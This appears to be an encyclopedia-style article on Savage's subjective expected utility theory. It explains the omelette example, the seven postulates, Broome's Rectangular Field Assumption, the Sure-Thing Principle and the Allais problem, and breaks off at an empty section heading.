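# Savage's decision theory and the Rectangular Field Assumption

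## States, consequences and acts in Savage's theory

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit with its beliefs and desires. Its best-known account of choice under uncertainty comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. In his 1954 book, Savage derives numerical measures of an agent's beliefs and desires from the agent's preferences among acts. This works only if those preferences cover a vast range of acts, including many that nobody could perform. The philosopher John Broome named this condition the Rectangular Field Assumption. Much of the later argument about Savage's theory concerns whether this condition is acceptable.

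Savage offered the theory mainly as a standard for reasoning. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised edition of the 1954 book), he compared his postulates with the rules of logic, which people also break but can still use to catch their own mistakes. He wanted the postulates chiefly "to police my own decisions for consistency". He also thought they might crudely predict how people behave, but little in his argument depends on that.

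### Preference

Roughly, an agent prefers one act to another if it would choose the first when those two were the only acts on offer. A single choice cannot distinguish preference from indifference, since an indifferent agent also has to pick something. Savage proposed adding a small bonus to every consequence of one act and seeing whether the agent then chooses that act. He admitted that this begs the question a little, because the tester must already know what the agent would regard as a small bonus. But he liked the alternative, asking the agent to report its preferences by introspection, even less. He thought preference must be something that decisions could in principle reveal.

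The basic relation is ≼, where f ≼ g means that the agent does not prefer f to g. If f ≼ g and g ≼ f both hold, the agent is indifferent between f and g.

### The omelette

In Savage's standard example, an agent has volunteered to finish making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside it. The agent must either use the sixth egg now or waste it. The agent can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away without breaking it.

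| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The columns are *states*. A state is a full description of the facts the agent is uncertain about and does not control. This example has two states, "good" and "rotten". An *event* is a set of states. The distinction between states and events matters little with only one doubtful egg, but if the agent were unsure about each egg in a dozen, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the event that exactly one egg is rotten would contain twelve of them.

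The six cells hold six different *consequences*. A consequence is anything that happens to the agent and matters to it. For Savage, this could involve money, health, the approval of friends or the will of God. Many authors say "outcome" instead.

Each row is an *act*, and Savage identified the act with the row. Let f be the act of breaking the egg into the bowl. Then

f(good) = six-egg omelette

f(rotten) = no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed

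and nothing more belongs to f. In mathematical terms f is a function: it takes a state and returns exactly one consequence. The other two rows are functions in the same way. If two courses of action had the same consequence in every state, Savage would count them as one act, since the agent could have no reason to care which of them it took.

Even given the state, an agent may not know what an act would lead to, such as whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelette. Savage included that uncertainty in the states as well. There are then four states, depending on whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. He similarly included later decisions in the acts. If a ruined omelette would force a further choice about breakfast, then "break into bowl" is several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if the omelette is ruined.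 Taken to its limit, this approach would have the agent choose a plan for its whole life at once. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" as practical advice, and accepted that people must work with small, artificially isolated problems such as this one.

### Expected utility

To choose among the rows, the agent has to weigh how good each consequence is against how likely each state is. *Utility* is a number for the first, higher for consequences the agent wants more. *Probability* is a number for the second, between 0 and 1. Savage's probabilities are personal: they measure the confidence of a particular individual, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its consequences, each weighted by the probability of the state in which it occurs:

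U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s), summed over all states s.

Suppose the agent gives the egg a 10 per cent chance of being rotten and assigns utilities on a scale from 0 for the ruined omelette to 100 for the six-egg omelette with nothing to wash. Suppose the saucer takes 5 points off any omelette, a five-egg omelette by itself is worth 80, and a five-egg omelette with the knowledge of a good egg wasted is worth 70. Then

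- break into bowl: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- break into saucer: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93
- throw away: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 = 71

and the agent should use the saucer. With the same utilities, the bowl becomes the better choice once the chance of rot falls below one in sixteen, and throwing the egg away becomes best once that chance rises above five in six.

Inferring an agent's beliefs and desires from its choice is harder than calculating the choice from given numbers. A second agent might give the egg only a 2 per cent chance of being rotten but hardly mind washing up, so that using the saucer lowers its utility by 1 point instead of 5. For this agent, the bowl has an expected utility of 98 and the saucer 98.6, so it also chooses the saucer, even though its beliefs and desires are quite different from the first agent's.

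A *representation theorem* addresses this problem. It shows that if an agent's preferences meet specified conditions, some assignment of numbers reproduces those preferences exactly. Savage's theorem is meant to recover probabilities and utilities together from preferences alone.

### What Savage took from his predecessors

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown how to find an agent's utilities when the probabilities are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method using an agent who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, and the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility ¾. The two end points are arbitrary. If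 Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, still three quarters of the way up. Utility scales are in this way like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have different zeros and degree sizes but give the same ordering of temperature differences. But the method needs lotteries with known chances, which the egg example doesn't provide.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked in the other direction, from bets to probabilities. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe a version in which a bettor names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event occurs, and the other party then chooses whether to buy or sell the ticket at that price. A bettor who names too high a price may have to buy at it, and one who names too low a price may have to sell at it, so the price reveals the bettor's probability. A price of $25, for example, corresponds to a probability of one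 quarter. A set of such prices protects the bettor against a guaranteed loss exactly when the prices obey the rules of probability. This time the method takes utility for granted, since it assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the bettor as the last.

Pawitan and Lee place the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey alongside de Finetti, and credit Savage with joining the betting tradition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. This is fair to de Finetti but somewhat unfair to Ramsey, who in 1926 had sketched a way to derive both degrees of belief and strengths of preference. As Bradley (2004) reconstructs it in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey first looked for an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to the agent in itself, that the agent thinks is as likely to be true as false. The agent thinks this if it doesn't care whether a bet gives it the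 better prize when the proposition is true and the worse when it is false, or the reverse. Ramsey could then use the proposition like a fair coin to measure how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another, and work out its other degrees of belief from those strengths. He never gave a full proof. Savage acknowledged that Ramsey's essays closely resembled the first five chapters of his own book in spirit.

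Savage also described his treatment of utility as "virtually copied" from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and he credited a passage in de Finetti with suggesting his way of comparing probabilities. He illustrated this method with two more eggs, one brown and one white. Someone is about to open both. We offer him a dollar if the egg he names is good, and we promise to replace both eggs with sound ones whatever happens. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it more probable that the brown egg is good. The promise ensures that only the dollar depends on his guess and on the condition of the eggs. Ramsey's ethical neutrality serves the same purpose for propositions.

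Savage turned this into a definition. For a given agent, event A is no more probable than event B if the agent does not prefer staking a prize on A to staking the same prize on B. Probability is then defined by preferences among acts, so no one has to supply chances in advance. Once he had numerical probabilities, Savage could treat acts as lotteries and measure utility using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

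### The theorem

Let S be the set of states and F the set of consequences, and let the agent's preferences ≼ rank all the functions from S to F. If the preferences satisfy Savage's seven postulates, then there is exactly one probability P on the events, and there is a utility u on the consequences, such that for any two acts f and g

f ≼ g if and only if U(f) ≤ U(g),

where U is expected utility as defined above, with an integral in place of the sum when an act has infinitely many possible consequences. The utility is fixed except for its zero point and its unit. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other utility does. In words, an agent whose preferences satisfy the postulates ranks acts as if it had definite degrees of belief and definite strengths of desire and always favoured the higher average. It need not do any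 calculating, or be aware of the numbers.

The theorem has two technical qualifications. First, P is *finitely additive*, meaning that the probabilities of two incompatible events add up to the probability that one or the other occurs, but the same need not hold for an infinite series of events. Second, u is bounded, so no series of consequences can increase in utility without limit. Savage had not noticed that his postulates implied this bound when he first published them, and was surprised when he and the mathematician Peter Fishburn later discovered it.

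These are the postulates, with the short names Savage used for them when he reviewed them together.

| Postulate | Savage's name | Content |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Simple ordering | The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive: if f ≼ g and g ≼ h, then f ≼ h. |
| P2 | Conditional preference well defined | A preference between two acts does not depend on the states where they have the same consequence. Most authors call this the Sure-Thing Principle. |
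| P3 | Conditional preference does not affect consequences | Learning that an event obtains does not change how the agent ranks consequences, unless it had regarded the event as virtually impossible. |
| P4 | Qualitative personal probability well defined | Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5 | The person has some definite preference | The agent is not indifferent among all consequences. |
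| P6 | Partition of worlds into tiny events | If the agent prefers one act to another, the states divide into finitely many events so small that giving either act any chosen consequence on one of them does not upset the preference. |
| P7 | Strong form of sure-thing principle | If the agent does not prefer f to any consequence that g might have, it does not prefer f to g; the same holds with the preferences reversed. |

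P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Pawitan and Lee add that P7 makes P3 redundant, a point that went unnoticed for decades. No set of two states can satisfy P6. In the omelette example, neither "good" nor "rotten" can be divided further. To apply the theorem there, one has to enlarge the world with something irrelevant to the decision that can split each state as finely as necessary. Savage suggested a coin that the agent could toss as many times as it liked.

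### More acts than the table holds

The agent in the kitchen can do three things, but Savage's theorem concerns a ranking of all the functions from states to consequences. With two states and six consequences, there are 6 × 6 = 36 of these. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with no saucer to wash in either case. A cook who knew the egg's condition before breaking it could achieve this. Adding a single toss of the coin increases the number of states to four and the number of functions to 1,296. In the formal summary on the end papers of Savage's book, acts are simply "arbitrary functions" from states to consequences, and the agent must have a preference between any two of them.

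## Why Savage's theorem needs every function to be an act

### The Rectangular Field Assumption

The *Rectangular Field Assumption* is that the agent's preferences rank every function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could perform it. With n states and m consequences there are mⁿ of these functions, so the omelette example has 6² = 36.

Broome introduced the name in *Weighing Goods* (1991), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The "field" is the set of alternatives that the preferences rank, and it is "rectangular" because the acts fill a whole grid. In the table below, the row gives the consequence if the sixth egg is good and the column gives the consequence if it is rotten, so each cell is one act. "Waste" means one good egg destroyed, and "none" means no omelette and five good eggs destroyed.

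| Good ↓ / Rotten → | six | six + saucer | five + waste | none | five + saucer | five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **six** | constant | · | · | **bowl** | spliced | spliced |
| **six + saucer** | · | constant | · | spliced | **saucer** | spliced |
| **five + waste** | · | · | constant | spliced | spliced | **throw away** |
| **none** | · | · | · | constant | · | · |
| **five + saucer** | · | · | · | · | constant | · |
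| **five** | · | · | · | · | · | constant |

Only the three acts named in the table are available to the cook. Six others are *spliced* from these, agreeing with one available act if the egg is good and with another if it is rotten. The six on the diagonal are *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. The other 21 fit none of these descriptions. The 36 acts form 630 pairs, and only three of these are choices the cook can face.

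The assumption specifies which acts the agent ranks. It is easy to overlook because it is not one of the seven postulates, which restrict how the agent ranks them. The computer scientists Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part I*, call it "a rather strong assumption" and say that Savage needs it for his theorem. They also rewrote P1 to P6 to apply to any set of acts, which required adding conditions to P2, P3, P4 and P6 of the form "if these spliced acts belong to the set". Savage could omit these conditions because the set of acts in his theory always includes the spliced acts.

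The assumption differs from completeness, the part of P1 under which the agent can compare any two acts. A cook who ranks only the bowl, the saucer and the bin has complete preferences over a domain of three acts. Another cook might consider all 36 acts and be unable to compare some pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates doubts about completeness with a person who may be unable to weigh two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The Rectangular Field Assumption raises a further difficulty because, while both of those prospects could easily happen, it brings in acts that could not happen.

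The assumption also doesn't imply that all the acts are available. A shopper can prefer a yacht to a bicycle without being able to afford either, and economists routinely study preferences separately from the constraints on choice. Savage relied on a similar idea, that one can question an agent about any pair of functions. But in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, Mongin and Pivato (2015) accept the separation only where the constraints limit what a person can get, as with the yacht. Where the constraints limit what can exist, the agent would have to compare impossible objects, such as a six-egg omelette made from five good eggs and a rotten one. Mongin and Pivato think this "seems to be nonsensical".

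### Weaker forms of the assumption

Savage's version is stronger than it has to be because it treats every set of states as an event and includes acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

Many authors start instead from a chosen collection of events and admit only *measurable* acts, which vary only with those events. If the chosen events concern the egg alone, for example, no act can depend on how a coin lands. Others consider only acts with finitely many consequences, which Savage called gambles and economists such as Baccelli and Hartmann call simple acts. Savage's first six postulates are enough to derive expected utility for these acts. Neither restriction removes any of the 36 acts in the kitchen example, since each depends only on the egg and has at most two consequences.

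One could also try to replace the Rectangular Field Assumption with two requirements that seem weaker: every consequence has a constant act, and splicing any two acts produces another act. The philosophers Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point out that Savage relies on both without stating either. Together, the two requirements already make every function from states to finitely many consequences an act.

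To see this, suppose act h has consequence x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on E₂, and so on up to xₙ on Eₙ, where the events cover all the states and do not overlap. We can build h in n − 1 splices. We start with the constant act for xₙ, then splice in the constant act for xₙ₋₁ on Eₙ₋₁, the one for xₙ₋₂ on Eₙ₋₂, and so on down to x₁ on E₁. If there are only finitely many states, every act has finitely many consequences, so the two requirements are equivalent to the full assumption.

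In the kitchen example, the six constant acts generate the other 30, with a single splice each. Splicing the three available acts generates only the nine in the top right corner of the table. These nine form a smaller rectangle, but it contains no constant acts, because no consequence that the cook can bring about with a good egg can also come about with a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu report that Fishburn noticed in 1970 that the consequences possible in one state may have no overlap with those possible in another. He knew of no proof for such a case that did not use constant acts.

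### How the proof uses the acts

Savage's proof starts by ranking consequences. It then compares events, turns those comparisons into numerical probabilities, and uses the probabilities to measure utility.

All of this relies on *conditional preference*, which is preference given that some event obtains. For Savage, an agent prefers f to g given E if it prefers f to g once both have been changed to match the same third act outside E. The Sure-Thing Principle ensures that the choice of third act does not matter. Savage calls an event *null* if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event, as it would be if it were certain that the event would not obtain.

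#### Ranking consequences

For Savage, preferring one consequence to another means preferring the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second. Pawitan and Lee suggest thinking of these acts as gifts instead of bets. P3 requires the agent to keep the same ranking given any non-null event. If the cook would rather receive a six-egg omelette than a five-egg one, the cook must still prefer the six-egg omelette given that the sixth egg is rotten.

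P3 allows Savage to compare complicated acts one event at a time. Suppose f and g each have finitely many consequences, and g's consequence is at least as good as f's in every state. Replacing f's consequences with g's, one event after another, turns f into g, and by P3 no replacement makes the act worse. So the agent does not prefer f to g. But this argument requires the agent to rank every intermediate act, each of which has g's consequences on some events and f's on the rest.

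Hartmann (2020) proved the redundancy of P3, mentioned earlier, in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*. In *Erratum to "Savage's P3 Is Redundant"*, Frahm and Hartmann (2023) corrected that paper's wording of P5 and P6 and noted that the result holds without either. A short argument from P1, P2, P4 and P7 confirms this.

Suppose the agent likes x at least as much as y overall, but prefers y to x given some event E. Let h be the act that yields y on E and x elsewhere. By P2, the agent prefers h to the constant act for x. But h yields only x or y, and the agent likes x at least as much as either, so by P7 the agent does not prefer h to that constant act. This is a contradiction, so no event can reverse the ranking of x and y.

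An event might still turn a preference into indifference. Suppose the agent prefers x to y overall but is indifferent between them given E. Then it is also indifferent between getting y for certain and getting x on E and y elsewhere. By P4, the same holds for every other pair of prizes, so the agent is indifferent among all consequences given E. P7 also applies to preferences given an event, so the agent is indifferent among all acts given E. This makes E null, and P3 does not apply to null events.

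The argument shows that P3 can be dropped from Savage's list of postulates, but it does not allow any acts to be dropped from his domain, since it uses constant acts, bets and the spliced act h. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) proved that none of the remaining six postulates follows from the others, so no other postulate can be dropped as redundant. Authors who consider only acts with finitely many consequences usually leave out P7, so they still need P3. Fishburn used a version of P7 that assumes slightly less than Savage's, but Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, proved that the two versions are equivalent given P1, P2 and P6.

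#### Comparing events

P5 guarantees that the agent prefers some consequence x to some consequence y. For each event A, let the bet on A be the act that yields x if A obtains and y if it does not. Savage counts A as more probable than B when the agent prefers the bet on A to the bet on B, and P4 ensures that this comparison is the same for every such pair of prizes. In Pawitan and Lee's example, someone who would rather stake a $100 prize on one horse than on another should have the same preference when the prize is $200.

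Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is a bet on "good", because it yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. To find out whether the cook thinks "good" more probable than "rotten", Savage has to compare this bet with its reverse, an impossible act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and a ruined one if it is good.

The comparisons must also behave like comparisons of probability. If event C overlaps with neither A nor B, then A should be more probable than B exactly when "A or C" is more probable than "B or C". This follows from P2, since adding C to both bets gives them the same new consequence on C. But each application of the rule involves four bets, and the agent must have preferences about all of them. Since Savage wants to compare all events, he needs a bet on every one.

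#### From comparisons to numbers

An ordering of events can obey all these rules without matching any numerical probabilities. Gaifman and Liu mention a 1959 counterexample with just five states. P6 rules out such orderings.

P6 requires that, when one act is strictly preferred to another, the states can be divided into events so small that changing either act's consequence on any one of them preserves the preference. Each altered act matches a constant act on that event and the original act everywhere else. For bets, this means that if A is less probable than B, one can divide the states finely enough that adding any one piece to A still leaves it less probable than B.

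Savage used this to divide the states into as many parts as he liked, so nearly equal in probability that any r + 1 of them together are at least as probable as any r. Other events can then be measured against these parts. Suppose the cook has a coin, and considers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses equally probable and unrelated to the egg. It would rather bet on "rotten" than on any 102 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 103 of them than on "rotten". Its probability for "rotten" then lies between 102/1,024 and 103/1,024, or between about 0.0996 and 0.1006. Twenty tosses would narrow the interval to less than one millionth, and ever finer divisions leave only one possible value.

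No finite set of states allows this. Among finitely many states, some non-null state must be the least probable. P6 would require dividing all the states into events that are each less probable than this one, and such events could contain only null states. The whole set of states would then be null, which contradicts P5. A countably infinite set can be enough. Harju and colleagues describe preferences that satisfy all seven postulates with the positive integers as the states. The omelette example has only two states, so it illustrates the acts that the theorem covers but not the theorem itself, which is why Savage uses a coin. Ten tosses increase the number of states to 2,048, and the number of functions from these states to the six consequences has 1,594 digits.

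#### Measuring utilities

Once the agent has probabilities, Savage can measure its utilities with von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. If we assign 0 to the ruined omelette and 100 to the six-egg omelette, we can find the utility of a five-egg omelette by comparing the constant act that yields it with bets that yield a six-egg omelette on some of the coin sequences and a ruined omelette on the rest.

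Suppose the cook prefers the sure five-egg omelette to a bet on 819 of the 1,024 sequences, but prefers a bet on 820 of them to the sure omelette. The utility of a five-egg omelette then lies between 79.98 and 80.08. If the cook is exactly indifferent when the bet's probability of success is 0.8, the utility is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

Both options in this comparison include outcomes the cook could not bring about. The constant act gives a five-egg omelette with no good egg wasted, even if the sixth egg is good. The bet mostly gives a six-egg omelette, even if the sixth egg is rotten.

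The same method gives 95 for a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash and 75 for a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash. One can now see how the theorem handles a choice that the cook really has. Take the act of breaking the egg into the saucer. If the egg is good, replace its consequence with a bet that has a 95 per cent chance of a six-egg omelette and otherwise ruins it. If the egg is rotten, replace its consequence with a similar bet that has a 75 per cent chance. The cook is indifferent to both replacements. The resulting act yields a six-egg omelette with probability

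0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93

and a ruined omelette otherwise. Breaking the egg into the bowl has the same two possible consequences, with a probability of 0.9 for the six-egg omelette. The cook should therefore prefer the saucer. Both of these acts are available, but the proof connects them through acts that are not.

P7 then extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences.

### What three acts leave undetermined

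If the cook's preferences covered only the three available acts, almost no step of this proof would be possible. No two of the acts share a consequence in either state, so P2 does not constrain how the cook ranks them. The three acts include no constant acts for ranking consequences and no pair of bets with the same prizes. In Chu and Halpern's version of the postulates for arbitrary sets of acts, P2, P3, P4 and P6 are all trivially true of the three acts, and P5 is false because it requires two constant acts. That leaves P1, which requires only that the cook put the three acts in some order.

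Every such order fits every probability strictly between 0 and 1. We can give each act a number according to its place in the order, and use that number as the utility of both of the act's possible consequences. The act's expected utility then equals that number, whatever the probability that the egg is good.

These utilities are strange, since they make a ruined omelette as good as a perfect one, but the problem remains with more reasonable utilities. The two cooks in the next table rank all six consequences in the same order, but one thinks the egg is probably good and the other thinks it is as likely to be rotten as good.

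| | First cook | Second cook |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability that the egg is good** | **0.9** | **0.5** |
| Utility of six-egg omelette | 100 | 120 |
| Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | 95 | 111 |
| Five-egg omelette | 80 | 76 |
| Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | 75 | 75 |
| Five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | 70 | 66 |
| No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed | 0 | 60 |
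| **Expected utility of bowl** | **90** | **90** |
| **Expected utility of saucer** | **93** | **93** |
| **Expected utility of throwing away** | **71** | **71** |

The expected utilities are identical, so the two cooks will make the same choice among the three acts. Letting them use a coin would not help to tell them apart. For example, breaking the egg into the bowl on heads and into the saucer on tails has an expected utility of 91.5 for both cooks. Choices among such plans could reveal how much better a cook thinks one act is than another, but not how likely the cook thinks the egg is to be rotten.

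An impossible act, the reverse bet, would distinguish the two cooks. It yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and a ruined omelette if it is good. Its expected utility is 10 for the first cook and 90 for the second, so the first strongly prefers the bowl to the reverse bet, while the second is indifferent between them.

Gaifman and Liu similarly conclude from the omelette example that preferences restrict the cook's probabilities and utilities without determining them. They add that this is usually true when there are finitely many events, but that there are exceptions. For example, an agent who is indifferent between a bet and its reverse must think the event and its opposite equally probable, as the second cook does.

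None of this proves that a theory needs every function to be an act. One extra act was enough to distinguish these two cooks, and Gaifman and Liu derive probabilities and utilities with far fewer constant acts than Savage, though by a different proof. Savage's proof uses whichever constant acts, bets and splices it needs at each stage, and the Rectangular Field Assumption guarantees that they are all available.

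### Additive values on other domains

Mathematicians have studied a more general version of this problem. An *additive representation* gives each state its own value function and ranks acts by adding up the values of their consequences:

V(f) = v₁(f(s₁)) + v₂(f(s₂)) + … + vₙ(f(sₙ)).

Expected utility is the special case in which each state's value function is the same utility function multiplied by that state's probability. Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman showed that preferences have an additive representation if they are continuous and satisfy conditions much like P2. Both assumed that the set of alternatives is a full Cartesian product, or rectangular field. Broome (2017) warns in *The Separability Theorems*, a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, that the published proofs of such theorems depend on an assumption that "may be objectionable in some contexts".

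Later work by Uzi Segal, and by Alain Chateauneuf and Peter Wakker, allows non-rectangular domains. Mongin and Pivato build on this work and give examples of why one might want such domains. Suppose, for instance, that every way of planting a farm yields more in a wet year than in an average one, and more in an average year than in a dry one. A rectangular domain would still include a plan that does best in a dry year, even though the farmer's real options form a narrower region that excludes it.

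The newer theorems require this region to be open and connected. It is *open* if every plan in it stays in it after small enough changes to the harvest in any kind of year. Each plan then lies inside a small rectangle of similar plans, so a theorem for rectangular domains can provide additive values locally. The region is *connected* if it is in one piece, so the values can be extended from one small rectangle to the next where they overlap. Extending the values along two different routes might still give conflicting results, so Mongin and Pivato also require the region to stay in one piece when restricted to alternatives with a particular quantity in a particular position, such as all the plans that yield exactly ten tonnes in a dry year.

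These results offer little help with the cook's problem because they concern quantities that can vary continuously, like tonnes of wheat, while the cook has six separate consequences. Even where the theorems apply, an additive representation does not by itself provide probabilities. The two cooks have the same additive values, up to a constant added in one state and subtracted in the other, but divide them differently between probability and utility. Mongin and Pivato need further assumptions to derive probabilities. In their model, the uncertainty has two independent sources, and preferences about what depends on one source stay the same however the other turns out.

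Mongin and Pivato suggest that theorists usually choose rectangular domains because they are much easier to handle mathematically. Part of the reason is that, on a rectangular domain, a condition like P2 is enough to establish complete preferences given each event, because the spliced acts needed to compare any two acts on that event always exist. On a smaller domain, some of these spliced acts may be missing, and some conditional preferences may then be undefined. For their own theorem, Mongin and Pivato avoid this problem by assuming from the start that the agent has complete conditional preferences, which is a stronger assumption than P2 on such a domain.

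## The Sure-Thing Principle and the acts it compares

Savage introduced the Sure-Thing Principle with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat were going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican were going to win. So he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance". The argument assumes that the purchase won't affect the result. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) describes a version with a mayoral election in which the argument fails because this assumption is false.

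Savage did not adopt this principle as a postulate because it depends on what the businessman would prefer if he *knew* something, and Savage's theory has no term for knowledge. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that his full statement also mentions events that the agent regards as "virtually impossible", which the theory has not yet defined either. One could add knowledge to the theory, and Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, states the principle in such terms and relates it to the result that people cannot have common knowledge of their decisions unless those decisions are the same. Savage instead wrote P2, which mentions only preferences among acts.

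### What P2 requires

P2 concerns any four acts that fit this pattern:

| | E | not E |
|---|---|---|
| **f** | X | Z |
| **g** | Y | Z |
| **f′** | X | W |
| **g′** | Y | W |

Each letter in the cells can stand for one consequence or a pattern of consequences across the states in that column. P2 requires that f ≼ g if and only if f′ ≼ g′. Since f and g both have Z outside E, any preference between them must come from the difference between X and Y, and f′ and g′ differ in the same way.

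The bowl and the saucer fit into such a table, at opposite corners. The expected utilities are those of the first cook.

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bowl** | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed | 90 |
| **Saucer if good, bowl if rotten** | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed | 85.5 |
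| **Bowl if good, saucer if rotten** | six-egg omelette | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | 97.5 |
| **Saucer** | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | 93 |

The first act beats the second by 4.5 and the third beats the fourth by 4.5, as P2 requires. But each comparison pairs an available act with one the cook could perform only by knowing the egg's condition in advance. If the cook's preferences leave out even one of the four acts, P2 doesn't restrict how the cook ranks the other three.

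The same table shows why conditional preference depends on P2. To find out whether the cook prefers the bowl *given that the egg is good*, we make the two acts match on "rotten". We could give both acts the bowl's consequence there, which produces the first pair, or the saucer's, which produces the second. Without P2, the cook's preference might reverse between the two pairs, and the preference given that the egg is good would then be undefined.

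P2 also supports the businessman's reasoning, as Liu (2017) proves in two steps in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*. The proof uses a spliced act that has the consequences of buying if the Republican wins and of not buying if the Democrat wins. Given that the Republican wins, the businessman prefers buying, so by P2 he prefers the spliced act to not buying. Given that the Democrat wins, he again prefers buying, so by P2 he prefers buying to the spliced act. By transitivity, he prefers buying to not buying. He has to decide before the election, so he could perform the spliced act only if the seller agreed to a contract that depended on the result.

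Liu also shows that P2 is stronger than the informal principle, using an example with two consequences. We can illustrate it with a traveller who mainly wants to know which clothes to pack, and whose destination, Cardiff or Bangkok, may depend on a coin toss. She wants heads to mean Cardiff if tails would mean Cardiff, and Bangkok if tails would mean Bangkok. These preferences violate P2. But on Savage's definition, they also mean that she has no preference between the destinations given heads, so the informal principle never applies to her.

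This result depends on Savage's definition. Suppose she wouldn't mind which city she went to if she knew how the coin had landed before she packed. Then, knowing either outcome, she would be indifferent between going to Cardiff whatever happens and letting the coin decide, but she is not indifferent now. If we take the businessman's "if he knew" literally, her preferences violate the informal principle as well.

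Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, recover more of the businessman's reasoning without adding anything to Savage's framework. They prove that, given P1, P2 is equivalent to the following condition on reasoning by cases. Suppose the states are divided into finitely many events, and the agent compares f and g on each event separately, with the same third act filling in the other states. If the agent does not prefer g in any of these comparisons, it does not prefer g to f overall.

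P3 is equivalent to a similar condition for events on which f and g each have a single consequence, so that the agent can rank the consequences directly. Baccelli and Hartmann think Savage meant the informal principle to cover both conditions, and they combine the two into one. In their example, an independent candidate is also standing. If the Republican wins, the businessman knows exactly what buying and not buying would lead to, and he prefers the consequence of buying. He would prefer not to buy if the Democrat won and to buy if the independent won, but given that one of those two wins, he prefers on balance to buy. The combined condition implies that he should buy, but neither P2 nor P3 alone does.

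They also prove that, for acts with finitely many consequences, Savage can replace P3 with a much weaker condition as long as he keeps P2. The main part of this condition is that an agent should not prefer g to f if the worst consequence of f is at least as good as the best consequence of g. These changes simplify the postulates but don't reduce the number of acts, since the case-by-case form of P2 involves two spliced acts for every event in the division.

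### The Allais problem

The best-known objection to P2 comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one of 100 tickets at random, and the agent's prize depends on the number. Numbered to match Savage's own discussion, the gambles are:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
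| **Gamble 2** | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| **Gamble 3** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| **Gamble 4** | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because an extra $100 does not seem worth the risk of ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. They will probably win nothing either way, so they accept a slightly greater risk for a larger prize.

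These preferences violate P2. Let E be the event that one of the first 34 tickets comes up. Gambles 1 and 2 have the same prize outside E, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Within E, Gamble 3 matches Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 matches Gamble 2. Under P2, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

No choice of utilities can reproduce the popular preferences either. If every ticket is equally likely, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

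0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

while preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires the opposite inequality. Nothing here depends on impossible acts, since a casino could offer all four gambles.

### Savage's answer to Allais

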